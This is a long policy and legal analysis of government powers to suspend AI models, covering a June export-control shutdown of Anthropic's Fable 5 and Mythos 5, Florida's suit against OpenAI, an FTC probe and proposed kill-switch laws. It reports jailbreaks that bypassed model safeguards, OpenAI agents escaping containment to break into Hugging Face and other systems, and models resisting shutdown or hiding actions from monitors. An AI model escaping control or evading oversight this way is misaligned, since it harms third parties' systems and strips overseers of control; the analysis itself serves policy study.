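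Banning only foreign nationals would have been a poor way to stop attackers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users register with an email address and don't state their nationality, that they can use a VPN, and that the directive didn't prevent an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. The ban would have kept out honest foreigners, including some of Anthropic's own engineers, but probably few spies.

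The government needed the wider effect to achieve its aim, but export law gave it power only over foreigners' access, and may not have given it even that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the technology, though it predicts that the government will cite distillation in response.

The government's position has some merit. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and a company that believes its model is that dangerous might reasonably be expected to know who its customers are. That argument supports requiring identity checks by some date, but Anthropic could not have introduced them for all its customers on a Friday evening.

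### Aim and suitability

Stopping hostile states from using a model to break into American systems is a legitimate aim, and the underlying model was powerful enough to make the worry reasonable. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking ranges. Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos from the public in April.

The case that the order was a pretext rests on Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon and on comments about the dispute. One administration official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, the matter might come down to an attitude fix that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who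 accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

The order probably still passes this test. Officials were responding to a specific technical report from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, the government wrote most of its justification after it had acted. Some of the grievances also came too late to explain the order. Officials resented Anthropic for enlisting Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat", but according to Axios that resentment came after the shutdown.

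The order does worse on suitability. The best argument for it is that officials were worried less about the handful of flaws in Amazon's report than about the bypass itself, which had worked once and might be extended to reach everything Mythos could do. No other public model offered those capabilities. On that view, showing that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration doesn't address the concern, because the demonstration still showed that Mythos's safeguards could be bypassed.

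But the evidence suggests that his technique gave no wider access. Anthropic found that it exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time it returned. An attacker could have obtained what Amazon did from GPT-5.5 the same evening, or from Kimi K2.7, which American export controls can't recall. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI's Daybreak could also find and patch flaws, and the government did not restrict it. Close to 100% of the harm from the danger demonstrated so far would have happened even with the two models offline.

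The Amazon report was an even weaker reason to suspend Mythos 5. That version was never meant to have most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a bypass of them revealed nothing new about it. Anthropic protected Mythos 5 by vetting its users, so the government needed evidence that the vetting had failed. The dispute over the telecoms company might have provided that evidence, but Anthropic said it had already cut off that customer.

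### Necessity

Officials say they had tried everything else. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their claim matters because most milder measures depend on the developer's cooperation. The government can't write a filter for Fable 5 itself, so if Anthropic had flatly refused to write one, an order to improve the classifier would have been unlikely to work.

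Their position would be stronger if they had given Anthropic longer. A company that is told of an unspecified threat at 1 p.m. and has until 2.30 to withdraw its main product can do little except obey or refuse. Officials could have sent Anthropic the evidence in writing on Friday and threatened to suspend Fable 5 on Monday unless it blocked the technique. Anthropic was already running a system that passed risky requests to Opus 4.8, and could probably have widened it over a weekend to catch most requests to repair code. This would have caused many false alarms but left Fable 5 available for everything else.

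A crude filter might not have satisfied the agencies, which were still rejecting Anthropic's changes after the models went offline. A proper repair took most of the 18 days. But the crude filter would have had to work only until engineers built a better one, and it would have been blocking something that other models did anyway.

The government could have limited the letter to countries such as China and Russia. It could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and trusted American organisations from the start, as it later did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Mayer Brown thinks more tailored controls remain possible, such as a published rule setting out which capabilities concern the government. Writing such a rule would take too long in an emergency, but with one in place, developers would know before the next emergency which capabilities might lead to restrictions.

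There is little sign that anyone compared these options. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which would normally involve the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and that it did not need one. He is probably right that the law did not require a review, but a reviewer from another department might have asked why defenders at vetted companies had to lose Mythos 5 because of a bypass in Fable 5. On the public evidence, the order fails the necessity test, most clearly for Mythos 5.

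### Balance, and the reaction to the order

Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days, and every other Anthropic model stayed available. A programmer could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model the week before. Most people had to use a very good model instead of a slightly better one.

Some customers say they lost much more. Legion LegalTech claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is a large claim, given that the product had been released only two weeks before the company sued, but it may be true of a small firm that had built its plans around the model.

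The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had no equivalent model to switch to. This work stopped for two weeks, and longer for any organisations that were not on Lutnick's list. Moussouris wrote that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She offers no data for this, but it is very likely true.

Some foreign politicians took the order as a warning about depending on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control, and Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call", Nolan reported. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Many of these politicians already wanted Europe to build its own AI, and the order gave them a real example. It also hurt every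 American developer that sells abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order made the strategy behind the government's programme for exporting American AI look irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Much of the domestic criticism concerned the process. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, complained of "zero due process" and mocked investors who had warned that President Biden would ban powerful models and were now cheering Trump for doing it (Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*). He blames the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling for letting the government ban any technology by invoking national security. He overstates the ruling, which concerned an act of Congress. His complaint about due process is much harder to answer, because Anthropic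 received a deadline before any explanation.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, both sceptical of AI regulation, predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". They compared the threat to a Sword of Damocles over every lab, in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). The prediction was partly right. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for a government preview, but released it widely in July, followed by GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is not a slow pace, though nobody knows what the schedule would have been without the controls.

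The order changed how companies deal with the government. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to officials up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the R Street Institute. In July Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route. Frightening other companies into compliance can't justify suspending Anthropic's models, though a supporter of pre-release testing might count that effect as the order's main benefit. The scheme is also no longer really voluntary if companies join it out of fear.

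A suspension of a day or two would have been much easier to defend. Suppose officials believed on the Friday evening that there was a 5% chance Amazon's technique could be extended to reach Mythos's full abilities. Two days without Fable 5 would have done its users little harm, and the government's testers could have used the time to try to extend the bypass and to run the same prompts on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If they had succeeded only with Fable 5, there would have been a strong case for keeping it offline until Anthropic had a fix. If they had failed, or if the other models had done just as well, Fable 5 could have been back by Monday while Anthropic worked on its classifier. The remaining 16 days are hard to justify unless the government had evidence, perhaps about the suspected Chinese group, that it has not made public.

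## Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development, and the federal consumer-protection investigation

Florida needs a judge's permission to halt OpenAI's development, unlike the Commerce Department, which could act against Anthropic within hours because it did not need such permission. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, still listed the motion as "under deliberation" in mid-November. No ruling seems to have become public by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI restarted the training it had paused and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

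### From the lawsuit to the motion

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing its dangers, and that the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it. No court has yet tested these allegations. All ten claims are under Florida law. Some rely on the state's consumer-protection act. The others, which include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the community in general), can cover the deaths and injuries that the act excludes.

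OpenAI moved the case to federal court on grounds that Florida called "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims, even though some of them rest on a breach of federal law. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal privacy law overrides part of it, though a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from Google in 2023.

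In June Florida asked the court to make OpenAI end unfair and deceptive practices "in the State of Florida", change how it handled young children's data, correct its safety claims, and pay damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other systems, Uthmeier also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

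That late addition is a legal weakness. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the court's ability to grant what the plaintiff is suing for. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned a freeze on a company's assets because no final judgment in the case could have dealt with those assets. Florida's courts do not have to follow that federal rule, but OpenAI will probably make the same argument. Florida's best reply is that it had already accused OpenAI of testing ChatGPT inadequately and had asked for any other relief the court thought appropriate. Amending the complaint to add the incidents would be safer for Florida.

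### What Florida wants the court to order

The motion contains six requests, according to Stan and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge can grant some and refuse others.

| Request | What Florida relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent safeguards | Break-ins and attempted break-ins by OpenAI's agents | Delayed products for customers everywhere |
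| No minors on ChatGPT | Alleged self-harm, violence and dependence among young users | Teenagers lose the product, and adults face age checks |
| No data from under-13s without parental consent and other protections | Collection that starts before sign-up, and false birth dates | Consent checks for a group OpenAI doesn't officially serve |
| No misleading claims about safety, reliability or accuracy | Advertising aimed at parents and families | Rewritten advertisements and warnings |
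| No human-like manner, including first-person language | Users' emotional attachment to the chatbot | A redesign that affects adults too |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Alleged addiction | Fewer prompts to continue, some of them useful |

The request about children's data is the easiest to justify. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Florida argues that violating COPPA is an unfair practice under state law, rather than suing under COPPA itself. The state makes two allegations that an inspector could check quickly: that ChatGPT starts collecting data before a visitor has an account, and that a child can open an account by typing a false date of birth.

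The legal dispute is about whether OpenAI knows it is collecting children's data, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers a service aimed at the general public only if the company actually knows this. Florida says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. OpenAI can answer that knowing some users lie about their age is different from knowing which ones. That answer gets weaker as its software for estimating users' ages improves.

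An order against misleading safety claims would also place little burden on OpenAI, and it is the normal remedy in a consumer case. OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a judge can compare with what the product does on a teenager's account. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is harder to challenge, because courts tend to treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk. Florida also cites a finding that about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors. The October 2025 study covered several companies' products, so it is poor evidence about ChatGPT a year later. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, but the order should identify the claims OpenAI must stop making, because a general ban on misleading people would only repeat the law.

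### Minors and human-like behaviour

Keeping every minor off ChatGPT is a much larger step. The harm Florida alleges is grave, and if a chatbot is encouraging children to kill themselves, an adult's convenience counts for little. But the state needs evidence about the current product. Walker and Lotz quote a passage in the motion in which the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, recalls his first reaction to testing ChatGPT: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." In 2025 the group had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI has since replaced the model and added parental controls and age estimation. Florida could cheaply rerun the same prompts on teenage accounts. If the failure rate were still near 53%, the case for a temporary ban would be strong.

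The ban would also be stricter than Florida's social media law. That 2024 law keeps children under 14 off certain platforms and lets 14- and 15-year-olds join with a parent's consent, while the motion would exclude even a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework. Minors also have free-speech rights, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games. A judge who found the danger proved could start with narrower limits, such as blocking conversations about self-harm methods on teenage accounts and requiring a parent's consent for younger teenagers. A full ban would be easier to defend if those limits failed new tests.

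The evidence is weakest for banning first-person language. Florida cites a 2025 study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real humans. But the researchers had told the model to play a human character. Without that instruction, people judged it human only 36% of the time. ChatGPT's users also know they have opened a chatbot. They can still become attached to it, but replacing "I can't help with that" with "This system can't help with that" probably would not prevent this. California has taken a milder approach since January 2026, requiring operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

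The request about prolonging conversations makes more sense, because OpenAI can measure and change how long sessions last. But a follow-up question that prolongs a conversation may be helpful, as when a tutor asks a student to try the next problem. An order could deal with this by covering only teenage accounts, late-night use, or conversations the user has tried to leave.

### Whether a consumer case can stop model development

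The request to halt new models addresses the most serious danger in the motion and targets OpenAI's research systems, where the worst agent incidents began. But consumer law is a poor basis for such an order.

Florida's act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines largely as advertising, offering or supplying something. Training a model that nobody can yet buy doesn't obviously qualify. Hugging Face was also not a consumer deceived by an advertisement for ChatGPT. Florida might argue that OpenAI deceived Floridians by promising safety while losing control of its agents. If the state proved that, the natural remedy would be to require OpenAI to stop making the promise or to disclose the incidents. Stopping the research would go well beyond correcting the deception.

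Public nuisance is a better fit, because Florida can use it to stop a danger to the community without showing that anybody bought anything. But in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's request for an order making gun manufacturers redesign their products. The court regarded this as an attempt to regulate by injunction, when regulation was the legislature's job. Uthmeier has an advantage over the county, since OpenAI still controls ChatGPT while people use it, whereas the manufacturers had already sold the guns. But he would still be asking one judge to write safety rules for an industry.

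Even if the court had the power to require "independent safeguards", the phrase would be a problem because it doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the safeguards must prevent or how well they must work. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Florida threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the company could not tell what would comply. Since OpenAI could face contempt proceedings for guessing wrong, it might stop more work than the judge intended.

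A more precise order would be easier to enforce. For example, the judge could bar OpenAI from training or testing agents with internet access until a named outside inspector had confirmed that the agents were isolated from other people's systems. OpenAI says it has already barred internet access during frontier training, so complying would require few changes. The inspection would provide most of the benefit, since OpenAI's earlier network controls had not prevented every escape. However, the consumer act probably doesn't provide a legal basis for such an order.

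Two earlier cases suggest how courts treat broad and narrow requests against OpenAI. In February 2026, a federal judge barred the company from using the name "cameo" in its Sora video generator while a trademark case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Another judge refused Elon Musk's broader request to bar OpenAI from various business activities but offered an early trial of the central dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. A judge in Florida could also offer an early trial, which would produce tested evidence much sooner without halting work before the facts were clear.

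If the court granted the injunction and later found that it should not have, OpenAI might recover none of its losses. A private plaintiff normally has to post a bond to cover such losses, but Florida judges can excuse the state from posting one. That is a reason to limit any early order about development to a few weeks.

### One state court and a worldwide company

Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, describes the motion as a request to restrict how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida. That is accurate for most of the motion. OpenAI can exclude teenagers or change its advertisements in Florida, although these changes wouldn't follow the state border exactly. But a halt to training couldn't be limited to Florida, so it would also delay the next model for customers elsewhere, such as in Ohio and Japan.

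OpenAI can object that the court has no authority over the incidents. Florida bases jurisdiction on OpenAI's sale of ChatGPT to Floridians. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear claims from patients who had bought and taken a drug in other states, even though its manufacturer also sold the drug in California. The break-in at Hugging Face has a similarly weak connection to Florida. The state would have to connect the break-in to a risk for its residents, for example by arguing that ChatGPT runs on the same models.

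Florida has more freedom to control what OpenAI sells within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pigs. By analogy, Florida could try to bar OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an outside tester had checked it. Florida has about 7% of the American population, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to allow the testing. If OpenAI refused, people elsewhere could still use the model. Such a rule wouldn't directly prevent an escape during training, but it would be much easier to defend than a worldwide halt. It would be easier still to defend as a statute, because the pork rule came from California's voters rather than a judge.

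Other states are pursuing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach. In August Alabama issued its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). If several states won separate injunctions, each could define an independent safeguard differently. A joint case would avoid that problem and be less likely to reflect one official's politics.

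### Whether OpenAI asked to be restrained

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has already agreed with him. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman called for a slowdown. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state argues in the motion, as Stan reports. The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

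OpenAI's own words help Florida. The company can hardly call the danger imaginary after stopping work because of it, and it would struggle to show that a two-week halt would ruin it when it had just chosen one of similar length. But calling for an industry-wide slowdown is different from consenting to an order that binds only OpenAI and leaves its rivals free to continue. If OpenAI wanted this injunction, it could have agreed to one in court, as Uthmeier invited it to.

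OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", Walker and Lotz reported. This is a reasonable objection to the halt on development, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, and a rival could release the next dangerous model while OpenAI waited. Florida should show that OpenAI's containment was worse than its rivals' if it wants to single out the company. The number of agents involved in the July break-in is some evidence that it was.

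The same reply doesn't answer the consumer claims. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, it doesn't matter whether Google misled them too. A company that takes an 11-year-old's data without parental consent doesn't need to wait for industry-wide rules before it stops, because COPPA already applies to the whole industry.

### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission can seek a nationwide order, so it avoids much of the difficulty over state borders. On 30 September, two days after Florida's motion, the commission said it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

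The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

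A subpoena lets the FTC collect evidence for an investigation, which is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow the subpoena, and the staff may later close the case without charges. If the commissioners have reason to believe a company broke the law, they can issue a complaint, which is still only an accusation. Many cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order without admitting fault. The FTC opened an earlier inquiry into OpenAI in 2023 and had announced no charges from it two years later. An official elsewhere should therefore not cite the subpoenas as evidence that either company's products are dangerous.

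The FTC has said little about its aims, but the documents it wants suggest some possible cases. It could compare the companies' privacy policies with what they did with users' data, or their public safety claims with their internal incident records. It might also treat poor containment of agents as an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency pursue a claim that a hotel chain's weak computer security was unfair to customers whose data hackers had stolen. A similar claim could cover the ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents leaked. It would be harder to extend to Hugging Face, which was a victim of the agents but not OpenAI's customer in the matter.

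### What the FTC has ordered in earlier AI cases

The harshest remedy the FTC has used against an AI developer is an order to delete data and the models built with it. The agency alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to train facial-recognition software. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar term on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent.

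The second case matters more for ChatGPT, given Florida's similar allegations. OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so some children's data may have gone into its models. An order to delete every model trained on that data would be far more drastic than a suspension because it would be permanent, and it would probably be disproportionate. If one training conversation in 10,000 came from a child, removing those conversations from future training would solve most of the problem without destroying a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Deletion might also achieve little, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its leading model in under three months, while an FTC case can take years. The order might reach only models that OpenAI had already retired.

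Rite Aid's case comes closer to a suspension. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. To use it after that, the company would have to test the system's accuracy, monitor it and shut it down if it could not control the risks. The order did not require Rite Aid to close any shops. An equivalent order against OpenAI might remove one feature for teenagers without restricting the rest of ChatGPT.

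The agency has since become more cautious about holding a company responsible for what its users might do. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce very large numbers of reviews containing false details, and the resulting order barred the company from selling a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the agency had not shown that anyone had posted a false review made with the tool. President Trump's AI Action Plan later called for a review of orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation.

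The Rytr reversal makes an FTC order against a general-purpose model less likely if the only complaint is that criminals could misuse it. The agency would have a stronger case over false safety claims or unlawful collection of children's data, because the company itself would be the wrongdoer. The FTC's usual data-security settlement lasts 20 years and requires an outside assessor to check the company every two years. A similar settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic would be a modest version of the independent safeguards Florida wants, though AI companies would need far more frequent checks. The penalties also increase once a company violates such an order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 without paying a fine, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order.

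## Who should hold the power to stop a model, and under what safeguards

The Commerce Department relied on export law in June and Florida relied on consumer law in September because neither had a law written for stopping a dangerous model. By December 2026 politicians and companies had proposed several such laws, but none had been enacted. The proposals differ most on whether an official should be able to act before a judge has seen the evidence.

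### The proposals

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, gave a state agency until 16 November to assess four changes to the law. The first would place independent verifiers inside the large labs, and the second would have them check the companies' safety documents. The third would require each frontier model to have a "kill switch" that the verifiers would test regularly. The fourth would require companies to report more of the incidents in which they lose control of a model.

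The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went further and recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, with a court reviewing the order afterwards. Companies would need verified plans for containing a model in several layers, which is sensible because one layer can fail, as OpenAI's block on internet access did. The state would also have a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes such self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input.

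Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He may have the power to stop a model before he has expert verifiers, because Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish even the criteria for becoming one.

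Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the state can stop a model. In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, it proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*).

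The company has also given members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) writes that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and that no other federal body could halt a frontier model on its own.

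OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter on 20 October. Stanciuc reported that the letter supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Requiring a company to build shutdown controls doesn't establish who may order it to use them, so under OpenAI's plan the company would presumably decide.

The most detailed text is the federal AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress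 to pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models and leaving companies to challenge the decision in court. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026) reports that lawmakers had not advanced the idea by late October. The German broadcaster DW reported that six lawmakers have separately proposed compulsory security audits, overseen by a new Commerce Department official. Such audits could supply the evidence for an order to block a model.

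| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop | When a court acts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report | State authorities | An emergency | A dangerous model; under a separate power, automated AI research | After the shutdown | Depends on the court's review |
| Anthropic's letter | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Release, internal use or further work | Before | On the judge's terms |
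| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Release or use | Before | On the judge's terms |
| OpenAI's letter | Presumably the company | The company's own judgement | Whatever the company chooses | No blocking orders proposed | When the company chooses |
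| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident that has already happened | Anything from one account to a whole model | After, if the company sues | No end date or return condition |
| Senate proposal | Federal government | Officials consider a model unsafe | Release | After, if the company sues | Undecided |

### What would trigger an order

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can act only after a "covered incident" outside testing. One kind is unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no injury, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

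This list is both too broad and too narrow. A coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitor would arguably qualify, although nobody would want to shut down a model for that. But if someone published a jailbreak that helped amateurs make a biological weapon, the Secretary probably could not act until somebody had used it.

The bill limits the first problem by requiring action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". However, this test compares the order only with the incident and leaves out the people who depend on the model. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency provision doesn't repeat that duty.

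The exception for testing is also a problem because the July break-in at Hugging Face began during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the exception covered it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill's text is dated 13 July, ten days before the sponsors introduced it, so the drafters may not have known about the break-in. They could fix the problem by making the bill cover any test that affects someone else's systems.

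Anthropic's draft bill would allow action before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage. 陈 objects that no publicly known AI safety incident has reached the bill's threshold. A threshold for catastrophes should rarely be reached, so this isn't a serious flaw in itself. The requirement that the harm be imminent is a bigger problem. According to 陈, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that runaway agents might take over the internet within six months if developers did not slow down. A judge could reasonably decide that harm six months away is not imminent, in which case the government could not act on Amodei's warning.

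### Acting before or after a judge

Letting an official suspend a model before a judge approves may stop a dangerous model sooner, but it may also shut down a harmless one. Whether to allow this depends on how likely the official's concern is to be correct and how quickly a court would reverse a mistaken suspension.

Suppose a judge needs one day to rule. If the alarm is real, shutting the model down immediately prevents $50 million of harm that day, after subtracting users' losses. If the alarm is false, users lose $6 million for each day the model is offline. These figures are invented.

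| Time until a court lifts a wrongful order | Cost of a false alarm | How likely the alarm must be to justify acting first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $6m | 11% |
| 5 days | $30m | 38% |
| 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted | $108m | 68% |

In the first row, acting first gains $50 million if the alarm is real and loses $6 million if it is false, so the official breaks even when the chance that it is real is 6 ÷ (50 + 6), or about 11%. If a correction took 18 days, she would need to be fairly sure the alarm was real. Fast review therefore protects the public as well as the company, because it lets an official act on weaker evidence.

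The Kill Switch Act gives weak safeguards to a company ordered to stop a model. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline. A better rule would make the order lapse after perhaps three days unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to go to court quickly, and a company too small to fund a lawsuit would get the same protection as OpenAI.

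Requiring a judge's approval first need not cause much delay, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if there is no time. Such an order normally expires within 14 days. But in an emergency, a judge who receives an alarming file from a security agency, with nobody present to dispute it, will probably approve the order, so prior approval may protect the company less than it appears to. It would still make officials write down their reasons, which the Commerce Secretary's June letter did not give.

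### An attack on a Friday evening

Suppose hospitals in three states report at 6 p.m. on a Friday that attackers have locked their patient records. Investigators find that the attackers used a hosted model, which they jailbroke with a method someone posted online that morning. The developer thinks it can block the jailbreak by Sunday and refuses to take the model down before then.

Under California's design, the state could order a shutdown by 7 p.m. and a court could review it the following week. The order could save lives that night, and if it were a mistake, users would lose the model for only a few days. It might be a mistake if the attackers were using a different model, or if doctors at other hospitals relied on this one.

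Under Anthropic's letter, the attorney general would have to get an evaluator's report, prepare a case and find a judge. With good preparation, that might take until midnight, which would mean five more hours of attacks. The federal draft could be much slower, because an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would still have to go to court.

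The government needs the power to stop a model for cases in which the company disagrees about the danger, as Anthropic did in June. In most emergencies, it would be enough for the company to turn the model off itself. Anthropic could argue that a responsible company would do so, and it accepts in its letter that every leading developer should be able to do so quickly.

California's approach is better in this case. The state should still choose the smallest step that would stop the attacks, and Anthropic is right that disabling one agent or customer can sometimes be enough. It probably would not be enough here, because anyone who had seen the post could open a new account.

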